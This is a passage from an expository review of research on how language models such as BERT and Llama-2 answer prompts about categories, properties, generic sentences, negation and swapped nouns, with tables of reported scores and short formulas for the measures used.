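Later models are also sensitive to wording. In *Exploring Prompt-Based Methods for Zero-Shot Hypernym Prediction with Large Language Models*, Tikhomirov and Loukachevitch (2024) tested 76 prompts on seven causal models, from the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Llama-2-7B (7 billion). They used the models to rank candidate hypernyms for each of 200 nouns and calculated mean average precision, which is 1 if all the correct hypernyms are at the top of every list. With Llama-2-7B, "is a" scored 0.44, "is a type of" 0.50 and "or some other", as in "robin or some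 other bird", 0.70. The smallest GPT-2 scored 0.55 with the similar "and any other", which is higher than the much larger Llama-2-7B scored with "is a".

They also compared the prompts with an earlier study that measured how often each pattern actually introduced a hypernym in web text. The patterns that were more reliable there tended to be better prompts, with a correlation of about 0.6 for Llama-2-7B. This fits the explanation from ambiguity. Models seem to do best with words that nearly always introduce a category, whether or not those words are common.

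### Two versions of the best result

The abstract of Hanna and Mareček's paper gives BERT's best accuracy as "up to 57%", while Cao and colleagues report it as 0.48. Both figures appear in the table. The best score for a prompt with only one category member was 48.3%, with repetitions counted as errors. The prompt with two members scored 51.7% when repetitions were counted as errors and 57.4% after removal of the target word.

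The higher score, 57.4%, also depended on the answer key, because to pair "robin" with "sparrow", the researchers had to know that both were in the bird category. When they instead paired each word with the one that had the nearest FastText vector, which requires no key, the score fell to 47.2%. That is still well above the 38.7% for "A robin is a ___" alone, so the second word helped even without the key, but it is below the 50.3% for the such-as prompt under the same scoring.

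### What else fits before "such as"

The such-as prompt's score of 48% may be too low. Hanna and Mareček checked 100 of the answers marked wrong in the answer key and judged 35 of them correct, including "felony" for "embezzlement", so they estimated a true P@1 of 66.4%. The same check raised the estimate for the "favorite" prompt from 35.7% to 76%, above the such-as prompt, although many of its extra correct answers were very general.

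Other answers had little to do with the target word. For names of cities, BERT often put "few" before "such as". This is normal English, as in "most cities, except for a few, such as Minneapolis", but "few" is not a category. In a second test of 1,500 words, which included many names and technical terms, "few" was among BERT's top 15 answers for 438 of them. With "My favorite ___ is", BERT's first answer was "word" for 305 of the 1,500. With the "type of" prompt, the most frequent first answer came up for only 37 words.

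*RaTE* (2023), which uses prompts to evaluate hierarchies of terms, shows that adding an article before the gap can change a model's completions. Completions of "___ such as shrimp" include "sides", "food" and "seafood". With "A" before the gap they include "lot", "variety" and "combination", and with "An" they include "ingredient" and "animal". A model can complete a such-as prompt sensibly without naming a category, so a wrong answer doesn't show that it lacks the knowledge. Hanna and Mareček don't treat right answers as proof of understanding either, because their method can't distinguish understanding from memorisation.

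### Finding a second member automatically

A category name and one of its members can clarify each other's meaning. "Ford" may refer to a carmaker, its founder or an American president, and "presidents" may lead countries, companies or universities. Hovy, Kozareva and Riloff (2009), in *Toward Completeness in Concept Extraction and Classification*, point out that "presidents such as Ford and ___" almost certainly refers to heads of state. They searched the web with patterns like this to find more members of a category, and with phrases like "___ such as dogs and cats" to find the categories.

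Liu, Cohn and Frermann (2023), in *Seeking Clozure*, applied the idea to BERT-large and call the second member an anchor. In their example, BERT completes both "A kea is a ___" and "___ such as keas" with "fish", though a kea is a parrot. With "parrots" added as an anchor, in "___ such as keas and parrots", BERT gives "birds".

They had BERT find the anchors itself, which avoids the need for an answer key:

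1. They put the target word into 11 patterns that list members of a category, such as "such as dogs and ___" and "especially dogs or ___".
2. For each pattern, they kept BERT's ten most probable words.
3. They gave each of these words a score, its average probability over the patterns that had it in their top ten.
4. They kept the five words with the highest scores and made a separate prompt with each.

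If $C_z$ is the set of patterns with the word $z$ in their top ten, and $P_i(z)$ is its probability in pattern $i$, the score in step 3 is

$$s(z) = \frac{1}{|C_z|}\sum_{i \in C_z} P_i(z)$$

The sum is divided by the number of patterns that produced the word, not by all 11, so a word that is very probable in a single pattern can get a high score. This may be why some of the anchors are strange. For "motel", BERT's anchors were "hotel", "yes", "sure", "restaurant" and "actually".

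Liu and colleagues counted an anchor as valid if it was close enough to the target word in WordNet under a shared hypernym. BERT's first anchor was valid for 66.0% of 200 common nouns, but for 28.6% of the 576 nouns from the singular and plural test, many of which are rare. Some anchors that failed this check could still be useful, such as "bird" for "murre", a seabird.

### Averaging over patterns

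The researchers compared three definitional patterns ("is a", "is a type of" and a variant with "kind") with six such-as patterns taken from Hearst's work. To rank possible categories, they averaged the logarithm of each word's probability over all $n$ prompts of a type:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_i(y)$$

With five anchors for each pattern, $n$ rises from 3 to 15 for the definitional patterns and from 6 to 30 for the such-as patterns.

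Because of the logarithm, a word must be reasonably probable in every prompt to rank high. Suppose "thing" has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001 in two prompts, and "bird" has 0.1 in both. A plain average would rank "thing" higher, at about 0.25 to 0.1. Averaging logarithms ranks words by their geometric means, so "bird", at 0.1, ranks above "thing", at about 0.02.

Liu and colleagues used an open vocabulary and counted an item as correct if the category was among BERT's top ten words, in the singular or the plural. They left out the target word, numbers and function words. By this measure, neither type of pattern was better overall. On the 576 nouns, the definitional patterns scored 66.8% and the such-as patterns 66.1%. The such-as patterns did better on the 200 common nouns (53.9% to 42.4%), and the definitional patterns did better on a set with many abstract and ambiguous words (46.7% to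 39.5%).

### The singular and plural test with new patterns

For the number test, Liu and colleagues chose one pair of prompts for each type of pattern:

| Type | Singular prompt | Plural prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A carrot is a ___. | Carrots are ___. |
| Definitional, anchored | A carrot or potato is a ___. | Carrots or potatoes are ___. |
| Such-as | ___ such as a carrot. | ___ such as carrots. |
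| Such-as, anchored | ___ such as a carrot or potato. | ___ such as carrots or potatoes. |

An item counted as correct only if the category was in BERT's top ten for both prompts. The six datasets range from the 200 common nouns of BLESS to more than 11,000 words in SHWARTZ, most of them names of people and places. Ravichander and colleagues' 576 nouns are in the second row:

| Right in both numbers (%) | Definitional | Definitional, anchored | Such-as | Such-as, anchored |
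|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS | 2.7 | 0.2 | 51.2 | 51.2 |
| Ravichander items | 4.5 | 2.3 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| CLSB | 3.5 | 0.3 | 60.9 | 65.0 |
| SHWARTZ | 0.4 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| EVAL | 1.7 | 0.1 | 26.2 | 32.5 |
| LEDS | 4.8 | 0.6 | 40.6 | 52.5 |

BERT passed for about 26 of the 576 nouns with the definitional pair, 265 with the such-as pair, and 297 when the such-as pair had an anchor. The singular definitional patterns put the category in the top ten for about two thirds of these nouns, so nearly all the loss must come from the plural sentence.

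Liu and colleagues attribute this to the range of words that can follow "are". BERT completed "Carrots are ___" with "grown", "eaten" and "orange", and enough such words fit to push "vegetables" out of the top ten. In the singular, the article in "A carrot is a ___" requires a noun, which rules these words out. Adding an anchor doesn't restrict the answer to nouns, since "eaten" fits both carrots and potatoes, and the anchored definitional pair scored even lower.

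A noun is the natural choice before "such as", whether the target word is singular or plural. The two such-as prompts also differ less than the two definitional prompts. Only the target word and its article change, and "vegetables" is the natural answer to both. Part of the improvement from 4.5% to 46.0% therefore comes from this smaller difference between the prompts.

The 4.5% can't be compared with the 36.6% that Ravichander and colleagues reported for the same nouns, because the tests differed. Ravichander and colleagues counted only BERT's first choice from a closed vocabulary. Liu and colleagues used an open vocabulary, which makes the test harder, but accepted any of the top ten answers, which makes it easier. They also used the larger BERT.

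### Requiring every pattern to work

A stricter test asked whether BERT had the category in its top ten for every pattern of a type. The scores on the 576 nouns were:

| Type | Ranking averaged over patterns (%) | Right in every pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | 66.8 | 42.5 |
| Definitional, anchored | 67.2 | 49.0 |
| Such-as | 66.1 | 32.8 |
| Such-as, anchored | 62.7 | 39.9 |

The such-as score fell by half, from 66.1% to 32.8%. BERT handles a change of number well in such-as patterns, but replacing "such as" with "especially" or "and other" still changes many of its answers. The definitional patterns score higher in the last column, but this doesn't show that they are more consistent, because BERT had to succeed with only three of them, compared with six such-as patterns.

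Anchors improved the strict score for both types of pattern on all six datasets. Liu and colleagues found that without an anchor, BERT often gave general words like "things" or "items" before "especially". It also named other members of the category, as in "A dog is a cat". About 30% of its predictions for "A dog is a ___" and similar prompts contained such words. An anchor made both errors less common. It also helped with abstract categories. BERT completed "excitement is a" with "thrill", "fear" and "rush", but gave "emotion" when the prompt included an anchor like "surprise" or "anxiety".

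### Where anchors hurt

In the same table, anchors lowered the averaged such-as score from 66.1% to 62.7%. One cause is that some words are ambiguous. "Fan" can mean a person or an appliance, and an anchor that fits one meaning leads BERT away from the other, which may be the one in the answer key. Other anchors are irrelevant, like "actually", or belong to the same topic but a different category, like "lake" for "wood".

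To test better anchors, Liu and colleagues took words from WordNet that have the same hypernym as the target. The averaged score on the 576 nouns rose to 84.6% for definitional patterns and 85.8% for such-as patterns. But these scores are weaker evidence of BERT's knowledge of the target word. If WordNet supplies "crow" as an anchor for "murre", BERT can answer "birds" without having learned what a murre is. An anchor that BERT picks itself at least comes from something it has learned about murres.

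With Llama-2-7B, too, the benefit of an anchor depended on the prompt. Tikhomirov and Loukachevitch found that an anchor raised the mean average precision of "is an ___ that" from 0.65 to 0.78 but slightly lowered that of "or some other". Anchored prompts did better only after the researchers made the hypernym (the category word) plural.

### How much of the plural drop belongs to the question

Liu and colleagues also repeated the number test with Ravichander and colleagues' nine category words as the only possible answers. Words like "eaten" and "orange" then can't compete, and BERT's first choice has to be right. The last two columns follow from the first three:

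| Type | Singular (%) | Plural (%) | Both (%) | Only one (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional | 70.8 | 52.3 | 43.6 | 35.9 | 20.5 |
| Definitional, anchored | 73.8 | 61.6 | 57.1 | 21.2 | 21.7 |
| Such-as | 47.6 | 64.6 | 42.7 | 26.8 | 30.5 |
| Such-as, anchored | 59.2 | 73.3 | 55.6 | 21.3 | 23.1 |

The such-as pattern no longer has a tenfold advantage, since the two types without anchors are right in both singular and plural for almost the same share of items, 43.6% and 42.7%. For about half of the nouns, BERT ranks the right category above the other eight after a plural noun and "are", but in the open vocabulary it nearly always ranks at least ten other words above the right category. The 4.5% therefore reflects the range of words that can follow "are" more than BERT's knowledge of vegetables.

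Competition from other words can't be the whole explanation, because the definitional pattern still lost 18.5 points in the plural when those words were excluded. The loose sentence may also have an indirect effect. If BERT predicts an adjective after "are", its ranking of the nouns may depend less on the target word. These scores can't show whether that happens.

The such-as pattern reverses the effect of number. BERT scored 17 points higher in the plural than in the singular, so plural nouns are not harder for it in general. The plural is the more natural form in this pattern. "Birds such as a robin" is awkward, and Hearst had already noted that nouns in text are often plural.

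Comparing the plural scores shows roughly how much the sentence matters. Changing "A robin is a ___" to "Robins are ___" lowers the score by 18.5 points. Switching from there to "___ such as robins" raises it by 12.3 points, or two thirds of the drop. With anchors, the best plural score (73.3%) is almost the same as the best singular score (73.8%). Most of the original drop therefore seems to come from the sentence around the plural noun.

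But many items still fail when BERT has to be right in both the singular and the plural. With the best pattern in the open test, 48% of the 576 nouns failed, even with ten guesses for each prompt. In the closed test, 43% failed. Only some of these failures come from the change of number. With anchored definitional prompts, about half of the failing items were wrong in both forms, which suggests that BERT hadn't learned the word or that the anchors led it to wrong answers. Adding anchors reduced the share of items that BERT got right in only one form from 35.9% to 21.2%, but the share it got wrong in both stayed about the same, at roughly a fifth of all items.

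Even that improvement may overstate how consistently BERT uses its knowledge of the target word. The singular and plural prompts contain the same anchor, so "potato" and "potatoes" could lead BERT to "vegetable" both times, whatever it knows about carrots. A fairer comparison might use the best prompt for each form, which is an anchored definition for the singular and an anchored such-as phrase for the plural. Liu and colleagues did not test that combination, but based on the separate scores, BERT could get anywhere from 47% to 73% of items right with both prompts.

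## Properties of things, where plural questions did better

Researchers can test whether a model knows that robins are small with a singular prompt, "A robin is ___", or a plural one, "Robins are ___". English adjectives have no plural form, so the right answer is the same word in both. Only the noun, its article and the verb change. This makes it a cleaner test of number than the one with category words, where the candidate answers and the article before the gap also changed.

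Apidianaki and Garí Soler (2021) gave BERT prompts of this kind in *ALL dolphins are intelligent and SOME are friendly*. Their 509 nouns came from a collection in which 725 people had described objects, and an answer counted as correct if people had listed that adjective for the noun. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing the Obvious*, reused the nouns and the prompts, and report an average of 3.1 listed adjectives per noun. Eight of the eleven prompts form matched pairs:

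| | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | a balloon is ___ | balloons are ___ |
| Usually | a balloon is usually ___ | balloons are usually ___ |
| Generally | a balloon is generally ___ | balloons are generally ___ |
| Can be | a balloon can be ___ | balloons can be ___ |

The other three exist only in the plural and begin with "most", "all" or "some".

Plural prompts did better overall. With the best one, "most balloons are ___", BERT could choose from its whole vocabulary, and its top ten words included at least one of the noun's listed adjectives for 56.4% of the 509 nouns. Yang and colleagues used the same prompt but had BERT-large rank only the 209 adjectives in the collection. Its top five included a listed adjective for 60.3% of the nouns. A program that counted how often each noun and adjective occur side by side in web text reached 65.2%.

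People who describe a balloon leave out many things that are true of it, so Apidianaki and Garí Soler also had people judge BERT's adjectives for 90 of the nouns. The judges' agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.39. Kappa corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If two judges would agree on half the adjectives by chance, a kappa of 0.39 means they agreed on about 70%. People partly disagree about which adjectives describe a thing, which makes BERT's absolute scores hard to interpret. This affects the comparison of singular and plural less, because both use the same answer key.

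### The matched pairs

Unlike the plain plural, "most" and "all" state how many balloons have the property, so the success of "most balloons are ___" could come from the added word instead of the plural. The matched pairs avoid this problem.

Yang and colleagues published scores for every prompt on 50 nouns from another collection, which lists about 6.6 adjectives per noun. They tested BERT-large, RoBERTa-large (a masked model with BERT's design, trained on more text) and GPT-2-large (a causal model). The table gives recall, the share of a noun's listed adjectives that the model ranked in its top ten, averaged over the nouns. The last row is the mean of the four above it.

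| Recall (%) | BERT, singular | BERT, plural | RoBERTa, singular | RoBERTa, plural | GPT-2, singular | GPT-2, plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 17.3 | 21.9 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 27.5 | 23.7 |
| Usually | 24.5 | 27.6 | 26.5 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 24.6 |
| Generally | 23.6 | 26.7 | 27.9 | 25.3 | 29.2 | 26.7 |
| Can be | 23.9 | 26.4 | 22.7 | 17.7 | 24.7 | 18.3 |
| Mean | 22.3 | 25.7 | 25.2 | 22.0 | 26.7 | 23.3 |

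BERT did better in the plural in all four pairs, which agrees with the result on 509 nouns, while RoBERTa and GPT-2 did better in the singular in all four. The gaps are small. With 50 nouns, three points is roughly ten adjectives out of 330. GPT-2's result also depends on the measure, since its mean reciprocal rank was higher in the plural for three of the four pairs. Still, these scores don't support a general rule that models describe things better in the plural.

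Adding "usually" to the plain singular prompt raised BERT's recall by 7.2 points, while making the prompt plural raised it by 4.6. "Most balloons are ___" scored 27.3%, about the same as "balloons are usually ___", and the prompts with "all" and "some" did slightly worse than the plain plural. Much of the advantage of "most" may therefore come from signalling a general tendency, which "usually" does just as well with singular or plural nouns.

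### Naturalness and frequency

Apidianaki and Garí Soler attribute BERT's better results with plural prompts to the plural being more natural. English speakers tend to use the plural to mention a general property, so plural prompts should be more like the text a model was trained on. In the paper's corpus counts, "apples are red" occurred 919 times and "an apple is red" 278 times.

The counts fit BERT's results but can't be the whole explanation. RoBERTa was trained on English text that included BERT's training text, yet it found more of the listed adjectives with singular prompts. Both sentences about apples are also rare for such an obvious fact. Yang and colleagues point out that writers seldom mention what everybody can see, and are more likely to write that some strawberries are delicious than that they are red. A model may learn the colour mostly from phrases like "red apples", which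 match neither prompt.

Even so, BERT named categories better after singular nouns but properties better after plural ones, so plural nouns as such do not explain the earlier fall in accuracy on categories, though rare plurals may have added to it. The kind of answer required made a difference. "Orange" was an error after "Carrots are ___" when the task was to name a category, but it would be a good answer when the task is to name a property.

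### When singular and plural differ in meaning

Meaning may explain why some wordings sound more natural than others. Linguists and philosophers call sentences like "Tigers are striped" generics. Leslie, in *Generics*, defines them as sentences that express general claims about kinds rather than particular individuals. English speakers can express generics with a plural without an article ("ducks lay eggs"), a singular with "a" ("a tiger is striped") or a singular with "the" ("the dog is a mammal").

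Singular and plural forms aren't always interchangeable. In 1973, the linguist John Lawler observed that "Madrigals are polyphonic", "A madrigal is polyphonic" and "Madrigals are popular" are all fine, but "A madrigal is popular" sounds odd as a general statement. Unlike popularity, having several voices is part of what makes a song a madrigal.

The linguist Ariel Cohen (2001), in *On the Generic Use of Indefinite Singulars*, argues that plural generics have two readings. One describes how things generally are:

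$$\text{Gen}_x\,[\text{madrigal}(x)]\,[\text{popular}(x)]$$

This means that, in general, if something is a madrigal, it is popular. The other reading refers to a rule, which can be a law, a social norm or a definition, and states that the rule is in effect:

$$\text{in-effect}\big(!(\text{madrigal}(x) \Rightarrow \text{polyphonic}(x))\big)$$

The symbol "!" turns the formula into the rule it describes. Singular generics have only this second reading, as rules. Nobody would think popularity could be a rule for madrigals, so "A madrigal is popular" has no sensible interpretation.

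In one example, a supermarket manager raises the price of bananas from 49 cents a pound to a dollar, but the cashiers keep charging the old price by mistake. "Bananas sell for 49 cents a pound" is then true on one reading, because customers still pay that price, but "A banana sells for 49 cents a pound" is simply false, because the rule has changed.

In *Definitional Generics*, Krifka develops the idea that such singular sentences are about language. On this view, someone who says "A madrigal is polyphonic" is telling the listener how to use the word "madrigal". But Krifka doesn't treat every singular generic as a definition. He reports Dwight Bolinger's intuition that "A tiger climbs trees" is true, while "To be a tiger is to climb trees" is not.

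Guerrini (2024), in *Revisiting kind predication*, attributes the difference to the plural noun. "Lions hunt" can be a law-like statement about any lion, or it can attribute hunting to the lions that exist, much as "the lions hunt" does for a particular group. A singular noun can't refer to that whole group, so it allows only the law-like statement. Guerrini marks the singular sentence about popularity as false, whereas Cohen insists that it is unacceptable rather than false. On either account, a competent speaker can accept the plural and reject the singular.

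### What people accept

Leslie, Khemlani and colleagues (2009), in *Conceptual and linguistic distinctions between singular and plural generics*, tested these judgments on 25 volunteers. They asked how natural each sentence would be for characterizing a kind in general, on a scale from −3 to +3:

| Property | Example | Plural | Singular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due to the kind of thing it is | Tigers have stripes | 2.46 | 2.14 |
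| Characteristic, but found in a minority | Ducks lay eggs | 1.93 | 1.72 |
| Merely common | Barns are red | 0.58 | −0.22 |
| Rare but striking | Sharks attack bathers | 0.28 | −0.24 |

The plural had a higher average for every type of property. The gap was small for the first two types, but merely common properties averaged 0.8 points lower in the singular. The volunteers rated these properties as natural in 59% of plural trials and 34% of singular ones.

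A model that completes "barns are ___" with "red" but ranks the word lower after "a barn is ___" may be following English usage. The two prompts aren't always equivalent questions, so a difference in the model's answers doesn't always show a gap in its knowledge.

It is less clear whether this explains BERT's preference. Cohen notes that an adverb makes the odd singular acceptable, as in "A madrigal is always popular." If BERT did worse in the singular because of the missing reading, adding "usually" or "generally" should close the gap. In Yang and colleagues' results, these adverbs reduced BERT's gap in recall only from 4.6 points to 3.1, and the gap in mean reciprocal rank grew. The meaning of the singular could explain a small part of the difference at most, and it does not explain why RoBERTa did better in the singular.

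Another restriction concerns groups. Cascino (2025), in *A is for a-generics*, had people rate sentences such as "A wolf hunts in packs" and "A bee dies after it stings" from 1 to 7. Other participants had judged whether the plural form of each statement was about individuals or groups. In the second experiment, with 91 participants, the singular form with "a" got lower ratings the more a statement was about a group, while the plural showed no such decline. With only 12 statements, the size of the effect is uncertain, but this is another case where switching between singular and plural changes more than the grammar.

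### Does this affect "robins are birds"?

Singular generics work best in statements about categories. Cohen points out that "A madrigal is a popular song" is acceptable but "A madrigal is popular" isn't, although both attribute popularity to madrigals. The longer sentence has the form that definitions have traditionally taken since Aristotle, naming a broader category ("song") and something that sets madrigals apart within it. "A robin is a bird" also names the broader category. Each individual robin is also a bird, so the restriction on groups doesn't apply.

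"Robins are birds" has more possible readings than "A robin is a bird", but it is true whether it is read as a definition or as a claim about all the robins that exist. In clear cases like this, if one sentence is true, the other must be too, as the singular and plural test of BERT assumes.

Words with several senses are an exception, because changing singular to plural can change which sense comes to mind. "A chicken is a coward" naturally explains the colloquial use of "chicken", while "Chickens are cowards" seems to be about the birds, although both sentences have the form of a kind-of statement. This should matter little for the 576 nouns in the BERT test, since each has only one sense in WordNet.

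Two sentences can be true in the same cases and still lead a reader to expect different words. Cohen observes that dictionaries that define words in full sentences nearly always use the singular. The Collins Cobuild dictionary defines a madrigal with "A madrigal is a song", then uses the plural to add that madrigals were popular in sixteenth-century England. If ordinary text follows a similar pattern, BERT could have learned to predict a category after "A robin is" and a description after "Robins are". That would help explain why it did better with singular prompts for categories and plural prompts for properties. This is still a conjecture, because dictionary entries are a tiny and unusual part of BERT's training text.

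### Generic sentences in recent models

Recent experiments on generics mostly leave out the singular. *MGen* (2025), a collection of millions of generic sentences from natural text, contains only plurals without an article. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the singular forms but tests the plural. *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024) is also limited to the plural.

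*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a comparison. Twelve models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini-3.8-Flash, rated how acceptable plural statements were. Twenty of the statements were about categories, such as "Dogs are mammals" and the reversed "Mammals are dogs". The models also answered a question about a single member, of the form "Suppose you encounter a duck X. How likely is it that X lays eggs?"

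For the category statements, every model tended to accept the plural version more readily when it gave a higher likelihood for the single member. The models' average likelihoods correlated almost perfectly with people's, at 0.98. Current models can evidently judge plural category statements sensibly. But the reversed statements make the task easy, and the relationship was weaker on 150 category statements from natural text, some of them technical, such as "Rabbits are hind gut fermenters". The two questions also differ in much more than number, so we can't tell from the ratings whether "A dog is a mammal" would get the same score as "Dogs are mammals".

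A model would have to distinguish properties that belong to a kind from those that are merely common to follow the human pattern in the singular. *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* (2026) reports that all the models tested were sensitive to how common a property is, but only the largest also separated cases like "airplanes have wings" from cases like "dogs wear collars" after controlling for how common and distinctive the properties were. A model that doesn't make this distinction has no basis for rating "a barn is red" as odder than "a tiger is striped", so any effect of singular or plural wording in smaller models probably has another cause.

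Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, examined the quantifiers that Apidianaki and Garí Soler had mixed with plain plurals. They told models that process both text and images that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" had an invented property, and asked whether a particular bear had it. They ran this test on two of ten models, after both had shown that they could recognise the animals and understood "all" and "some". Both were most likely to answer yes after "all bears", less likely after "bears" and least likely after "some bears", as children and adults are. In the models' internal vectors, sentences with "every bear" grouped with those about "all bears", even though "every bear" is singular.

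## Keeping the words and changing the meaning

A model that only associates "robin" with "bird" could pass every test of rewording. Researchers therefore also make edits that keep most of the words but change the meaning. *Invariant Atoms* (2026), for example, uses pairs of requests about the behaviour of domestic cats, with "hunting" in one and "sleeping" in the other.

*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a way to measure how models respond to both paraphrases and changes of meaning. The models give a caption $c$ a score $s(c)$ for how well it fits an image. For a paraphrase $c'$, the average difference $|s(c) - s(c')|$ should be near zero. For a caption $c^{\dagger}$ with a changed detail, such as a colour, $s(c)$ should be higher than $s(c^{\dagger})$.

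### "Not" in BERT's prompts

After "A robin is not a ___", BERT still preferred "bird" to "tree". Ettinger found the same error for all 18 nouns and both sizes of BERT. These were BERT-large's five most probable words for two of the nouns:

| Prompt | Top five words |
|---|---|
| A hammer is a ___ | hammer, tool, weapon, nail, device |
| A hammer is not a ___ | hammer, weapon, tool, gun, rock |
| A robin is a ___ | bird, robin, person, hunter, pigeon |
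| A robin is not a ___ | robin, bird, penguin, man, fly |

Adding "not" left "hammer" first and three of the five words on the list. It had some effect, since "gun", "rock" and "penguin" are all true completions, but the effect was too weak to displace the false ones.

The negated prompts are hard to score because almost any noun makes "A robin is not a ___" true, so Ettinger compared pairs of words instead of reporting accuracy. People also show a trace of the same error. Fischler and colleagues measured the N400, a brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word that reflects how well the word fits its context. Even after "A robin is not a", the response indicated that "bird" fit better than "tree", although people who have time to think know that "A robin is not a bird" is false.

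BERT did much better on a few sentences that someone might say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___". In the negative sentences of this kind, BERT-large always gave the true completion ("easy") a higher probability than the false one ("difficult"). It never did so in less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very ___". Ettinger suspects that the natural statements are more frequent in the training text. This extra set had only 16 items, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

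Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, extended the 18 pairs to 770 with a template and wrote another 750 with the help of GPT-3. They measured how often a model's first answer changed when the sentence contained "not". For BERT-base, this was 17% on the original pairs, 54% on the template set and 36% on the GPT-3 set. For BERT-large, it was 54% on the template set and 40% on the GPT-3 set.

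BERT therefore reacts to "not" more often than the original 18 pairs suggested. But a changed answer can still be wrong. In the table above, BERT-large's first word changes from "bird" to "robin", which counts as sensitivity even though "A robin is not a robin" is false. Some answers may also have changed because one sentence in a pair had "a" before the gap and the other had "an".

### Negation in later models

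*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Truong and colleagues in which larger models were sometimes less sensitive to negation than smaller ones. Training on instructions reduced the problem.

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on 648 pairs of prompts. A typical negated prompt is "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___". They compared only two answers for each prompt, such as "mammal" and "frog", so guessing would be right half the time. The models were right 92% to 97% of the time without the negation, but only 45% to 58% of the time with it.

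However, adding the negation moved the models' preference towards the right answer in 95% to 98% of the pairs. A model could still be wrong after such a shift if, for instance, it went from rating "frog" a hundred times as probable as "mammal" to rating it only twice as probable.

Zhou and colleagues traced some of these errors to attention, which carries information from one position in a text to another. In the later layers, attention promoted words associated with "amphibian", whether or not the sentence negated it. When the researchers blocked attention to the rest of the sentence from a certain layer onwards, accuracy on the negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best layer for each model.

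Commercial chatbots make similar mistakes. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and negated them, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Across all eight models, the rate ranged from 37% to 71%. When the models changed their answer, they nearly always named something of the right type, such as another city.

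Some of this may be a sensible response to a strange question, since a chatbot could treat "not" as a typing mistake. But that can't easily explain why models repeated their original answer under negation more often when they had been more confident in it. If a model used its knowledge to work out what to exclude, the negated question should be easier when the model is confident that the capital is Madrid. If "not" only weakens an association, a strong association will still produce the original answer.

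Yoon and colleagues found such weakening inside Gemma 3 12B. One of its attention components normally draws on the word that identifies the answer ("Spain"). The component's attention to that word fell from 36% to 9% when the model handled negation correctly, but only from 38% to 17% when the model repeated its answer despite the negation. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures more to a competing shortcut. In both accounts, the model registers "not", but other influences outweigh it.

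Yoon and colleagues improved Gemma's handling of negation by further training it to make larger corrections when its original answer was more confident. On five sets of questions not used in the training, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 47% to 85%.

### Swapping the two nouns

Swapping the two nouns in a sentence is a stricter test than negation, which adds a word. "A robin is a bird" is true and "A bird is a robin" is false, but both contain the same words, so a model that has learned only that "robin" and "bird" go together has no basis for favoring either sentence.

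Guerin and Chemla (2023), in *It is a Bird Therefore it is a Robin*, turned this into a score. For a hyponym $h$ and its category $c$, they compared the probability of the category word in the two positions:

$$\sigma(h, c) = \log \frac{P(c \mid \text{A } h \text{ is a \_\_\_})}{P(c \mid \text{A \_\_\_ is a } h)}$$

Suppose BERT gives "bird" a probability of 0.20 in "A robin is a ___" and 0.05 in "A ___ is a robin". The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, which is 4, so it is about 1.39. A positive score means that "bird" is more probable in the correct direction. If the second probability were 0.40 instead, the score would be about −0.69. An ordinary cloze test would not reveal this difference, because "bird" would be just as probable in the first sentence as before.

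They took pairs from four sources and tested five models, all related to BERT. The table gives the mean score, with the standard deviation in brackets, for the two main sizes of BERT:

| Source | Pairs | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 110,663 | 0.38 (3.85) | 0.79 (3.89) |
| T-REx | 2,489 | 1.14 (3.45) | 1.58 (4.00) |
| ConceptNet | 49,572 | 0.85 (2.76) | 1.07 (3.12) |
| BLESS | 1,200 | 0.68 (3.42) | 1.62 (2.99) |

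Every mean is positive, so the models did better than chance, but on average they scored 45% of the pairs in the wrong direction because the scores vary widely. A score of 0.38 means that the category word is about 1.5 times as probable in the correct position, but one standard deviation below that, it is about 32 times as probable in the wrong one. With over 100,000 pairs, even a small average advantage is statistically clear, but it is weak evidence about any particular pair.

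WordNet also contains many obscure words. BERT-large did better on BLESS, which has more familiar words. If the model's scores follow a bell curve, about 29% of the BLESS pairs would score below zero, compared with 42% of the WordNet pairs.

A negative score is not always an error. Guerin and Chemla used BERT to select the wording for each pair from several options, including "the" as an article and "is a kind of" as the verb phrase. They hid both nouns during selection so that it would not favour either direction. But "The bird is a robin" is a natural and often true sentence about a particular bird. If the selected wording used "the", a high probability for "bird" in the first position would be reasonable.

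The results also depend on the scoring formula. A second score compares the probability of "bird" after "A robin is a" with that of "robin" after "A bird is a", and corrects for how probable each noun is when the other is hidden. With this score, BERT-base's mean rose to 1.13 on WordNet and fell to 0.11 on BLESS.

A model may also learn from its training data that relations work in both directions. *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020) reports an experiment in which BERT learned artificial facts, some of which showed that certain relations were symmetric. BERT then reversed nearly 100% of facts, whatever their relation. The researchers call this set-up unfair, because BERT had seen no evidence that some relations work in only one direction. When they supplied such evidence, BERT still recognised only 15% of new one-way facts as one-way.

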